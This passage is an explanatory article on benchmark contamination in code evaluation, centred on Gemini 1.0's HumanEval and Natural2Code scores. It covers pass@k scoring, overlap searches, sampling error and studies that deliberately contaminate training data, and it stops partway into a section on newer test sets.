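# HumanEval, Natural2Code and test-set leakage in the Gemini 1.0 report

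## HumanEval, leaked test data and what the Gemini report said

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021, became one of the most widely reported tests of how well AI language models write code. Google's Gemini Team (2023) gave HumanEval scores for the two larger Gemini 1.0 models, Ultra and Pro, in its technical report, *Gemini*. The team also gave scores on Natural2Code, a second Python test that Google had made itself and kept private, and warned that leaked test data might be affecting benchmark results.

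A benchmark such as HumanEval is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. If a model's training data includes the tasks and their solutions, the model can score well by reproducing memorized answers, and its score overstates how well it solves new problems. Google's warning and its private test are both relevant to whether this happened with HumanEval, but how much they establish depends on how the two tests work and exactly what the team wrote.

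### How HumanEval works

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval to test Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Until then, researchers had mostly graded generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. But two programs can do the same job with very different text. When the OpenAI group tried one common similarity measure on Codex's output, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, so they decided to grade code by running it.

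Each HumanEval problem consists of a function signature (the line that names a function and its inputs), a docstring (a description of what the function should do, often with worked examples), a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests. A unit test calls the function with a particular input and checks the result. The model receives the signature and the docstring and writes the body of the function, which must pass all the unit tests.

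The following problem is not in HumanEval but has the same form:

```python
def longest_gap(days: list[int]) -> int:
    """Given the days of a month on which a shop was open, in
    increasing order, return the largest number of closed days
    between two openings. Return 0 for fewer than two openings.
    >>> longest_gap([1, 2, 6, 8])
    3
    >>> longest_gap([5])
    0
    """
```

One line is enough to solve it:

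```python
    return max((b - a - 1 for a, b in zip(days, days[1:])), default=0)
```

Suitable tests would try the two lists above, an empty list, and perhaps `[1, 31]`, where the answer is 29. A program that doesn't subtract 1 would count four closed days between the 2nd and the 6th and fail, with no partial credit. A correct program passes whether the model worked it out or reproduced it from its training data.

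The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. Language models choose their output partly at random, so one try per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore drew *n* = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and estimated the more general pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

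The fraction is the probability that *k* programs picked from the 200 all fail. For *k* = 1 the bracket reduces to *c/n*, so a problem on which 50 of 200 programs pass contributes 0.25, and pass@1 is the average of these contributions. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. The problems varied widely in difficulty. On three example problems, Codex's chance of success with one attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

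### Why OpenAI wrote new problems, and then published them

OpenAI trained Codex on Python files collected in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub already held solutions to many existing exercises. Chen and colleagues mention more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site whose problems made up part of another recent coding test. Scores on existing problems would have been hard to interpret, so the group wrote new problems by hand.

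They added that this was "not a guarantee for problem novelty". The caution is sensible because some of the problems resemble simple job-interview questions, and someone writing a small exercise about adding up certain numbers in a list may well write one that others have written before. But Codex could not have been trained on the published test itself, because OpenAI had gathered the training data more than a year before HumanEval came out.

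Later models had no such protection. OpenAI released HumanEval on GitHub, with the reference solutions and tests, so that other groups could use it. Anyone who later gathered public code the way OpenAI had would also pick up HumanEval unless they took steps to exclude it. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) mentions later variants that translate the problems into more programming languages or add tests, and each of these puts more of the material into circulation.

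The presence of HumanEval and its solutions on GitHub is leakage, the spread of test problems or solutions to places where developers gather training data. Contamination is the presence of that material in a particular model's training data. Leakage makes contamination likely but doesn't prove it. A developer may have collected its data before the copies appeared, as OpenAI did for Codex, or may have excluded the sites that hold them. It may also have searched its data for test material and removed it, a step known as decontamination. Such a search can miss copies, particularly if it looks for matching text and a copy has different variable names or is in another programming language.

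A test problem could also enter a model's training data without ever appearing on a public web page, because developers buy data from contractors and license it from other companies.

### What the Gemini team wrote about leaked data

In the first version of *Gemini*, from 6 December 2023, the team wrote, "We filter our evaluation sets from our training corpus." A later version says the team would "search for and remove any evaluation data" before training began. Neither version explains what counted as a match, how much material the team found, or whether the search could have caught a lightly edited HumanEval solution.

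Another difficulty is that the later sentence appears in a section on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, while the HumanEval scores belong to post-trained models, which Google had trained further to follow instructions and write better code. The Gemini Team said the prompts for post-training came from vendors, licensed third-party sources and synthetic generation. They don't mention searching for test problems at this stage, though they may well have done so.

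The evaluation section returns to the subject right after the coding results. The team gave Ultra's scores on HumanEval and then on Natural2Code, a new held-out test set (one that developers keep out of the training data) "where we ensure no web leakage". They then wrote that evaluation on "these benchmarks" is challenging and "may be affected by data contamination". The phrase refers to a whole table of text tests, including HumanEval, exam questions, school mathematics and translation, and the team did not single out HumanEval.

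After training, the Gemini Team searched for leaked data a second time, in what they called an extensive analysis, and "still found some minor issues". They therefore withheld some results, "e.g." those on LAMBADA, a 2016 test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The wording suggests that the filter used before training had missed something, and that the team withheld results on other tests too, though they named none. LAMBADA still appears in the appendix, in the list of reasoning tests behind a chart that compares the Gemini models by type of ability. It is unclear whether LAMBADA scores went into that chart.

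The Gemini team kept HumanEval in the report but did not publish the leak search's results for each test or the threshold for what counted as minor. HumanEval may have had no matches at all, or a few that the team judged harmless. Readers could reasonably infer that the search found no serious leak, since the team dropped LAMBADA and would presumably have dropped HumanEval too if it had found one. The team probably wanted readers to draw that inference. In a note to the table, it described the Gemini models as "decontaminated" to explain why it had chosen decontaminated scores for a rival model, Meta's Llama 2.

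After describing an experiment with HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the team called for better benchmarks "with no leaked data" and named three tests it had chosen for this reason. Two were chosen for being recent. They were the 2023 edition of a translation test and a set of problems from American mathematics competitions in 2022 and 2023. The team described the third, Natural2Code, as "internally generated from non-web sources".

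The Gemini Team issued a general warning, reported unspecified minor issues, and kept HumanEval in the table. They did not write that HumanEval had leaked or that they built Natural2Code to replace it. The report does imply some worry about HumanEval. Natural2Code tests the same skill in the same programming language, and its scores are in the next row. The only advantage the team claimed for it was freedom from leakage, which they would have had little reason to mention if they had fully trusted the public test. HumanEval and its solutions had been on GitHub since 2021, so contamination was possible, but neither that nor the team's precaution shows what was in Gemini's training data.

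### What Google disclosed about Natural2Code

Google has publicly described Natural2Code in only a few phrases, some of them in the technical report. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), the launch post, adds that the test uses "author-generated sources instead of web-based information". The benchmark table on Google's web page for Gemini describes it as "HumanEval-like, not leaked on the web". The same words appear in the source notes to Statista's *Code benchmark comparison between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 in 2024* (2023), released in December 2023, so Google was probably using them at or soon after the launch.

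These phrases do not identify who wrote the problems. Google's own engineers or contractors may have written them, and "internally generated" does not rule out some help from a language model. The evaluation section of *Gemini* does not include the number of problems or an example. It also does not specify whether the prompts consist of a signature and a docstring, as in HumanEval, or how many unit tests, if any, check each answer.

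The Gemini Team also did not explain how they had used Natural2Code while building the models. Even if a private test never leaks, it can lose some of its value when developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of a model, because this gradually fits the model to the test. For safety testing, the team separated the evaluations that guided development from strictly held-out ones, which were usually run by a different group that passed back only general lessons. They did not say whether Natural2Code had any comparable protection.

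The appendix does not give such details, though the team referred readers to it for a "comprehensive list" of benchmarks. In the first version of *Gemini*, that list covers six kinds of text ability, such as factuality, reasoning and summarization, as well as images, video and audio. It includes no coding tests, neither Natural2Code nor HumanEval, and the appendix to the later version omits them too. The list does include the other two tests that the team had named as safe from leaks, the translation test and the competition problems.

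Google describes Natural2Code as a Python test from internal sources. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, wrongly describes it as 402 problems in Python and Java, taken from the queries of people using online coding services. Those details belong to a different test with a similar name, which *NaturalCodeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced some five months after the Gemini launch.

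The most important omission for the comparison with HumanEval is evidence about difficulty. "HumanEval-like" is the closest that Google came to calling Natural2Code a matched test set, meaning a new test written to resemble an older one in format and difficulty so that people can compare the scores. Google could have supported that description by showing that human programmers find the two tests equally hard, or that models trained before either test existed do about equally well on both. Without such evidence, a gap between a model's two scores, or the lack of one, has more than one explanation. If Natural2Code were easier, a model that had memorised part of HumanEval could score the same on both. If it were harder, a model that had never seen either test would do worse on Natural2Code, and its HumanEval score would wrongly look inflated.

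## What the Gemini and GPT-4 scores on the two tests show

The Gemini Team gave scores on both tests for four models, its own Ultra and Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. If the Gemini models had memorized leaked HumanEval problems and their rivals had not, Gemini's advantage should shrink on a private test. According to the scores in *Gemini*, it does:

| Model | HumanEval | Natural2Code | Change (points) |
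|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 74.4% | 74.9% | +0.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 67.7% | 69.6% | +1.9 |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 73.9% | +6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.1% | 62.3% | +14.2 |

Ultra leads GPT-4 by 7.4 points on HumanEval, or about 12 of the 164 problems, and by 1.0 point on Natural2Code. Pro leads GPT-4 by 0.7 points on HumanEval, or about one problem, but trails it by 4.3 on Natural2Code. The team also listed HumanEval scores for Claude 2, Grok 1, Inflection-2 and Llama 2 but gave no Natural2Code scores for them, so only OpenAI's two models can be compared with Gemini on both tests.

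All four models scored higher on Natural2Code, the private test, than on HumanEval. If the two tests are equally hard, leakage should have made the HumanEval scores higher instead. Suspecting leakage in Gemini's case is still understandable, because Google launched Gemini nine months after OpenAI launched GPT-4, and copies of HumanEval had probably spread further by the time Google gathered its training data.

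### The missing drop

Suppose a model can solve 65% of problems like HumanEval's without having seen them, and has also memorized solutions to a fifth of the test. It will pass the memorized fifth and 65% of the rest, for a score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 72%. On an equally hard private test it would score 65%. No model in the table shows a drop like this, so leaked problems could have raised Gemini's scores only if Natural2Code is the easier test.

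The scores are consistent with that. Suppose that GPT-4 had memorized none of HumanEval, and that its rise of 6.9 points measures how much easier Natural2Code is. Without memorization, Ultra would then score 74.9 − 6.9 = 68.0% on HumanEval, and memorizing a fifth of the test would raise that to its reported 74.4%. Pro would score 62.7% without memorization, and memorizing about 13% of the test would raise that to its reported 67.7%. Neither amount is absurd for a test that had been on GitHub for two years.

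GPT-3.5 doesn't fit this calculation. It gained 14.2 points, twice as much as GPT-4, so no single figure describes how much easier Natural2Code is. An easier test may simply help weaker models more, because stronger ones already solve most of the easy problems. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 fell from 18.9 points to 11.6, or 61% of its former size, which Gemini's training data could not have caused. If Ultra's lead over GPT-4 had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have been 4.5 points on Natural2Code. Easier problems could therefore explain nearly half of the drop in Ultra's lead, but not why Pro fell behind GPT-4.

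Google also wrote Natural2Code, chose the prompts and did the grading. If its engineers tried out problems or prompts on Gemini while developing the test, Natural2Code might suit Gemini better than GPT-4. But this would raise Gemini's scores on the private test and hide some of the effect of contamination, so it can't explain why Gemini's advantage shrank.

### Different versions of the models

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that each row of the table gives one model's scores on both tests, which is probably wrong for at least three of the four rows.

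OpenAI published GPT-4's score of 67.0% on HumanEval in March 2023. The Gemini Team measured GPT-4's 73.9% on Natural2Code that November through OpenAI's API, which lets outside software send prompts to a model. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 in the meantime, and the team did not say which version they used or how they worded the prompts. Some of the 6.9-point rise may therefore come from a better model or a better prompt. If so, Natural2Code is harder than the rise suggests, and the scores are weaker evidence that Gemini memorized HumanEval answers.

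The team gave only a published GPT-4 score for HumanEval, though they could have tested GPT-4 on it themselves in November as well. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they gave both a published GPT-4 score (50.3%) and one they had collected through the API (52.9%).

The two Gemini rows have a different problem, because the HumanEval and Natural2Code scores in each row probably come from models at different stages of training. The December 2023 version of *Gemini* marks both HumanEval scores "IT", for instruction-tuned, and the later version marks them "PT", for post-trained. Neither version marks the Natural2Code scores. The team seem to have added the marks score by score, since they marked Ultra's result on a translation test but not Pro's. The Natural2Code scores therefore probably come from models that had only been pre-trained, although someone may just have forgotten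 the label.

The mismatch in versions matters because the team wrote that post-training gives "a significant boost to both code quality and code correctness". They published no scores from before and after post-training on either coding test. If post-training would have added 6.4 points to Ultra's Natural2Code score, Ultra's lead over GPT-4 would have been 7.4 points on both tests. The mismatch could then explain the whole drop in Ultra's lead without any leaked data.

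HumanEval problems could also have entered the training data during post-training, since the team described removing test data only from the pre-training data. In that case, part of the "boost" on HumanEval would be memorization. Scores for the pre-trained and post-trained models on both tests would help distinguish these possibilities, and Google presumably could have produced them.

### How much of the gap could be chance

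A different set of 164 equally suitable problems would have given each model a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For a model that solves a share *p* of *N* problems, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

On HumanEval, the standard error is 3.4 points for Ultra's score and 3.7 for GPT-4's. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(3.4² + 3.7²), or about 5.0 points. Ultra's lead of 7.4 points is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 14% of the time.

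The scores are not independent, because both models attempted the same problems and the same problems tend to be hard for different models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a paired comparison, question by question, which removes the variation the models share. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates that for two models that solve about half the HumanEval problems, a gap has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level, or about 8 points in a paired comparison. For models that solve around 70%, the same formulas give roughly 10 and 7 points. Ultra's lead would be significant only in the paired comparison, and only narrowly.

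A paired comparison depends on which problems each model solved. Ultra's lead of 12 problems might mean that it solved 16 that GPT-4 missed, while GPT-4 solved 4 that Ultra missed. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. If the numbers were 36 and 24, the lead would still be 12, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 16% of the time. Google did not publish results for individual problems, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

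Ultra's lead over GPT-4 falls from 7.4 points on HumanEval to 1.0 on Natural2Code, and this change matters more to the question of leakage than the size of the lead. Even if Natural2Code had enough problems to make its sampling error negligible, the error on HumanEval would make the 6.4-point change only 1.3 standard errors if the two models' scores are independent, or about 1.8 if the paired error is near 3.5 points, as Wang's rule of thumb suggests. Neither is significant at the 5% level.

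Nobody outside Google can compute the sampling error on Natural2Code, because Google has not said how many problems it contains. The test would need about 14,600 problems, some 90 times as many as HumanEval, for Ultra's 1.0-point lead to be significant under the independent calculation. The team wrote that Ultra "achieves the highest score" on Natural2Code, but it would be safer to call that result a tie with GPT-4.

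### What other groups measured on HumanEval

Other researchers ran the same families of models on the same 164 problems and got very different scores. In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested Gemini Pro and OpenAI's models in December 2023. They gave every model the same short instruction to complete a Python function and set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. Pro solved 59.8% of the problems, which is 13 fewer problems than in Google's table. The group suspected that different prompting caused the gap. They could not test Ultra, which Google had not yet released.

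Their result for GPT-3.5 was even further from Google's table. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version they tested, solved 74.4% of the problems, while Google's table lists GPT-3.5 at 48.1%. Gemini Pro scored 14.6 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo in this test, although it is 19.6 points ahead of GPT-3.5 in Google's table.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, ran GPT-4 that month on several of the benchmarks Google had chosen for Ultra. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports a GPT-4 score of 87.8% on HumanEval. Both companies used zero-shot prompts for HumanEval, meaning prompts with no solved examples. Microsoft did not rerun Ultra but took its 74.4% score from Google.

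Microsoft named a November 2023 version of GPT-4 for one of its other results but didn't name a version for HumanEval. An older version could have reached that score, since Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, had measured GPT-4 at 88.4%, one problem more than Microsoft's result, before Gemini came out. They gave GPT-4 each function signature and docstring with a simple instruction to write the code. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, scored 73.2% in the same study.

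| Model | HumanEval, *Gemini* | HumanEval, Liu and colleagues | HumanEval, Akter and colleagues | HumanEval, Microsoft | Natural2Code, *Gemini* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 74.4% | – | – | – | 74.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 67.7% | – | 59.8% | – | 69.6% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% (Turbo) | 87.8% | 73.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.1% | 73.2% (ChatGPT) | 74.4% (Turbo) | – | 62.3% |

The outside scores for GPT-4 also differ from one another. Akter and colleagues measured 76.8%, which is 18 problems below Microsoft's result. The prompt, the model version and the way Akter's team processed the answers may all have contributed to the gap. The team did not add missing import lines, for example, so a program with the right logic could still fail.

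With Microsoft's HumanEval score in place of OpenAI's, GPT-4 leads Ultra by 13.4 points on HumanEval, about three standard errors, and trails it by 1.0 on Natural2Code. GPT-4 then scores 13.9 points lower on the private test than on HumanEval, instead of 6.9 points higher. GPT-3.5 also goes from a large gain on the private test to a loss of 11 or 12 points, depending on the rerun.

The reasoning that made Gemini look contaminated would now make OpenAI's models look contaminated. If the two tests were equally hard, GPT-4 would have had to memorize just over half of HumanEval to score 87.8% on it and 73.9% on Natural2Code. That is a lot, and at least part of the drop has more ordinary explanations.

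Google's prompts may not have suited GPT-4. Google measured GPT-4 at 52.9% on MATH in November, and Microsoft got 68.4% a month later. The two companies prompted the model differently and may have used different versions of it. But if Google's setup lowered GPT-4's score on MATH, it could also have lowered its score on Natural2Code.

Stricter grading is another possibility. Liu and colleagues found that HumanEval's unit tests let many wrong programs through and that 18 of the reference solutions had defects, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999. They corrected the solutions and graded the models again with about 80 times as many tests. On the same problems, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Both new scores are within three points of what Google reported for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on Natural2Code. That may be a coincidence, but the regrading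 shows that stricter tests can produce a drop of about this size without any change in the problems.

Models can also rank differently on two coding tests because the tests require different things. Akter and colleagues used a second Python test, ODEX, which draws on a wider range of software libraries. GPT-4 Turbo was 2.4 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval but 6.8 points behind on ODEX. They traced a significant portion of the ODEX errors to missing imports and outdated library calls. This reversal is larger than Pro's, which went from just ahead of GPT-4 on HumanEval to 4.3 points behind on Natural2Code.

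Google has kept Natural2Code private, so no outside group could rerun it to check the reported scores. OpenAI looked for contamination more directly by searching GPT-4's training data for HumanEval problems.

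## Evidence from training data and from deliberate contamination

HumanEval leaked onto GitHub, but that alone doesn't show that a given model trained on it or that the model's score rose as a result. Searches of training data can help establish whether a particular model trained on the test. Experiments that deliberately add test material to training data give some idea of how much this raises scores.

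### How an overlap search works

An overlap search looks for passages that a test and a model's training data have in common. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a simple version. OpenAI removed everything except letters and digits from both texts, then picked three random 50-character substrings from each test problem. If any of the three appeared in a training document, the problem counted as contaminated. OpenAI searched only for the questions, not the answers.

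The invented shop problem from earlier, including its signature, docstring and examples, contains 192 letters and digits. If someone posted a copy with "shop" changed to "store", the search would still have about a 95% chance of finding it, because at least one of the three substrings would probably not include the changed word. But if the copy reworded the whole description and renamed the function, the search would miss it, because the two versions would share no 50 characters in a row, even though the same line of code solves both. The search would also miss a file that contained only the solution.

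The search can also flag harmless matches. OpenAI found an overlap of about 21% for DROP, a reading test with questions about Wikipedia passages. Any large collection of web text includes Wikipedia, so a model can easily have trained on a passage without seeing the question. GPT-4's score on DROP did not fall when OpenAI left out the matches.

Reworded copies are probably the bigger problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. They used a language model to judge whether a training passage posed the same task as a test problem, or a broader task that included it, then checked how many of these duplicates the usual searches would have caught. OpenAI's method caught 6.5% of the duplicates of Codeforces problems and 0.3% of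 the duplicates of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises similar to HumanEval. Combining all the methods they tried raised these figures to 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data for test material, so the easiest copies to find were probably gone, and the same methods might do better on unfiltered data.

### OpenAI's check of GPT-4

OpenAI's search matched 25% of HumanEval, or about 41 problems, with GPT-4's pre-training data. The overlap was about 0.6% for a large set of exam questions and 1% for a set of school mathematics problems. Some of the HumanEval matches may be similar exercises rather than copies, but a match required 50 identical characters in a row, which is unlikely to be a coincidence in most cases. This is fairly direct evidence that GPT-4 was trained on text from HumanEval.

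It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4's score rose as a result. GPT-4 solved 67.0% of all the problems and 65.58% of those without a match. OpenAI listed the difference as −2.12%, which is a relative change:

$$\frac{65.58-67.0}{67.0}=-2.12\%$$

The score fell by only 1.42 percentage points. OpenAI did not list a score for the overlapping problems, but it can be calculated from the other figures. If GPT-4 solved a share *x* of the overlapping quarter, then 0.25*x* + 0.75 × 65.58% = 67.0%, so *x* is about 71%.

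GPT-4 therefore did nearly 6 points better on the 41 overlapping problems than on the other 123. With so few problems, the standard error of that gap is about 8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 10 points on the overlapping problems to an advantage of about 22. Since the overlapping problems make up a quarter of the test, contamination could have added anywhere from nothing to about 5 points to the overall score.

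More problems would not entirely fix this, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. OpenAI made the same comparison for the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and found that GPT-4 answered 64% of the overlapping multiple-choice questions correctly and 84% of the others. The overlapping questions were probably harder, since training on them is unlikely to have made GPT-4 worse at them. Overlapping HumanEval problems could also be harder or easier than the rest.

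The 123 problems without a match may also be contaminated. If GPT-4 had trained on reworded copies or bare solutions of some of them, memorization would have raised its score on both groups, and the comparison would understate the effect of contamination. OpenAI also tested the base model, before further training on human feedback, and did not search the data for that later stage. It thought contamination there was unlikely because the dataset was much smaller.

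The overlap still matters for the comparison with Gemini. Ultra's shrinking lead on Natural2Code suggests contamination in Gemini only if GPT-4's HumanEval score was roughly clean, and OpenAI's check can't guarantee that. The overlap also weakens the inference that Google would have dropped HumanEval if its own search had found many matches, because OpenAI kept HumanEval with a quarter of the problems overlapping. OpenAI did drop BIG-bench after finding parts of it in the training data.

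### Searching public training data

GPT-4's training data is secret, so outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's search. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections of training data instead. They looked for HumanEval's reference solutions rather than its questions, reasoning that a model is given the question anyway and has to produce only the answer.

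They began by sliding a window the length of each solution across the training files, one character at a time, and scoring how closely the text matched. The score, based on Levenshtein distance, falls as more single-character edits are needed to turn one text into the other. They then took the 500 closest passages for each problem and compared them with the solution using Dolos, a plagiarism detector for students' code. Dolos compares the structure of programs and ignores variable and function names. Each passage received the higher of its two scores, and a solution counted as seen if any passage scored 100.

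The text and structure measures detect different copies. One MBPP solution, which checks whether all the numbers in a list are different, scored 79 on text but 93 on structure against a program that did the same thing with other names. Another solution appeared in the training data almost word for word, but someone had turned most of it into comments, which the computer skips when it runs a program. That copy scored 91 on text and 0 on structure. Such a thorough search takes a lot of computing time. The group estimated that searching one collection's Python files for the MBPP solutions would take 520,000 processor-hours, or about 59 years on a single processor.

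A score of 100 doesn't prove that a passage is a copy. In an example from the preprint by Riddell and colleagues, a solution that counts the positive numbers in a list scored 100 on structure against unrelated code that counts the numbers at or below zero.

The search found perfect matches for 12.2% of HumanEval, or 20 problems, in the GitHub part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. It found 18.9%, or 31 problems, in the Python part of StarCoderData, a filtered subset of a code collection called the Stack. Models did far better on these problems than on the rest:

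| Model | Training data | All of HumanEval | Matched problems | Matched problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | StarCoderData | 30.5% | 64.5% | 22.6% |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | The Pile | 14.6% | 60.0% | 8.3% |
| Pythia-12B | The Pile | 9.8% | 50.0% | 4.2% |

(Pythia's score on the matched problems follows from its other two scores.)

These falls are much larger than GPT-4's, but they are not good evidence of leakage. The Pile dates from 2020 and OpenAI released HumanEval in 2021, so the matches in the Pile can't be copies of the published test. They must be false alarms or similar code that already existed. Sixteen of the 20 problems matched in the Pile also have a match in StarCoderData, so about half of the StarCoderData matches could have the same explanation. The developers of the Stack had also removed text that matched HumanEval. The remaining matches in StarCoderData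 may include disguised copies of the test, but the 18.9% doesn't measure how much of the test leaked.

The falls could still reflect memorization, because a memorized solution can help a model whether or not it came from HumanEval. But problems whose solutions appear in many places are likely to be easy, which could also explain the falls. Riddell and colleagues tested this by checking how a model did on problems matched in the collection it had not trained on. For MBPP, the results point to memorization. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the problems matched in StarCoderData, its training data, and 33.8% of the others. CodeGen-NL, which had trained on the Pile, solved 11.5% of the same matched problems and 21.7% of the others, so the matched problems were not easier for a model trained on different data.

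The same check on HumanEval points to a difference in difficulty. The group's figures imply that CodeGen-NL solved between 3 and 7 of the 15 problems that matched only StarCoderData (20% to 47%), and between 5 and 9 of the 129 that matched neither collection (4% to 7%). The problems matched in StarCoderData were much easier even for a model that had not trained on it. Some of the fall in StarCoderBase's HumanEval score may still come from memorization, but the study can't show how much.

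A model does not always benefit from training on a solution. One MBPP problem is to compute the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on. StarCoderBase's training data contained at least ten programs similar to the reference solution, but the model wrote a program that added up every whole number below n. The best way to measure the effect would be to retrain a model without the matched solutions and compare the scores, which Riddell and colleagues did not have the resources to do.

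### Adding test material on purpose

Adding test material to a model's training usually takes less compute than retraining the model without it. The Gemini Team came close to adding such material for HellaSwag. They gave Pro and Ultra a hundred extra training steps on website extracts corresponding to HellaSwag's training set, which is separate from the validation questions used for scoring. With one solved example in the prompt, Pro then scored 89.6% and Ultra 96.0%, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4 under the same prompting.

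The main table in *Gemini* lists 84.7% for Pro and 87.8% for Ultra, but those scores come from prompts with ten solved examples. The differences of 4.9 and 8.2 points therefore reflect both the extra training and the change of prompt. The proper baseline would have been one-example scores from before the extra training, which the team did not publish. If ten examples help more than one, as they often do, the extra training had a larger effect than these differences suggest.

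The experiment shows how easily a ranking can change. Ultra trails GPT-4 by 7.5 points in the main table but leads it by 3.7 after a hundred extra training steps. However, the added extracts corresponded to HellaSwag's training questions, not the ones used for scoring, so the gain might not come from memorized answers. The team reported no similar experiment with HumanEval.

### How the effect depends on the dose

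In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on data that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). MATH is not a coding test, but like HumanEval, it requires a model to write out a solution instead of choosing from a list.

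With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as uncontaminated ones, which solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training data, scores jumped to near the maximum. The models had learned the text rather than the mathematics, since scores fell back to almost zero when the group reworded the problems or changed the numbers, however many copies the models had trained on.

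For almost all the models, training on a single copy of the test made the reference solutions markedly more predictable but did not noticeably raise the share of problems solved. Proving that a model trained on HumanEval would therefore not prove that its score rose.

The threshold of 100 copies is unlikely to apply to GPT-4 or Gemini. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and shorter solutions were easier to reproduce, both of which would make HumanEval easier to memorize. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on more fresh data reduced the effect of contamination, and leading developers use far more data. Later training can also overwrite what a model has memorized. When the group trained heavily contaminated models further on MATH's separate training problems, they became worse at predicting the test solutions. Post-training could therefore have weakened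 any memorization of HumanEval from the Gemini models' pre-training.

Spiesberger and colleagues did use code. They took a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters and trained it further on half of a set of MBPP problems, using either exact copies or reworded versions with new solutions. They then tested it on both halves and on HumanEval:

| Extra training | MBPP, half used in training | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
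|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Training on exact copies mostly helped with the copied problems, which is consistent with memorization. Training on reworded versions helped about equally with both halves. It also raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, or about two standard errors, although the group had added no HumanEval problems. A search for HumanEval in the extra training data might therefore have found nothing.

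The higher HumanEval score may not have been inflated. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than Olmo, wrote the new solutions with a comment explaining each line, and the group tested them. Olmo may have become better at writing short Python functions, which is what HumanEval is supposed to measure. But if it only became better at this kind of exercise, the score would overstate its ability to do other programming work.

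The group also tried to estimate the effect of a realistic level of contamination, using murder mysteries instead of code. From Olmo's data, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. They reproduced that rate by replacing 500 of 10,000 training examples with four reworded versions of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 13 to 17 points higher on those mysteries than models trained on clean data, and 10 to 11 points higher on 125 other mysteries from the same test.

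The contamination rate may be less realistic than it sounds. If 4 in 10,000 examples duplicated each of MBPP's 257 test problems, duplicates would make up about a tenth of the training data, unless many examples matched several problems. Olmo also showed no advantage on the other mysteries after five passes, and the advantage appeared later partly because the model trained on clean data got worse.

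Neither group varied the number of HumanEval copies in a model's training data, so their results don't show how many points a given amount of HumanEval leakage adds to a model's score. Researchers who can't see or change a model's training data can instead write new problems and check whether the model does worse on them.

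## Fresh and private test sets since the report

A lower score on a new test is good evidence of memorization only if the old and new tests are equally hard and the same version of the model takes both with the same kind of prompt. Google's 2023 comparison probably didn't meet all of these conditions. The model must also not have seen the new problems, and both tests must be large enough, with their sizes made public.

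HumanEval's small size limits any such comparison. If a model solves 80% of its problems, a drop on a new test would have to be about 6 points to be significant at the 5% level, even if the new test were unlimited in size. The drop would have to be about 9 points if the new test were as small as HumanEval.

### New problems: LBPP, GSM1k and LiveCodeBench

*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, by Alexandre Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, introduced LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), a set of 161 new problems in HumanEval's style. The group also searched public GitHub repositories for HumanEval's prompts and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99.

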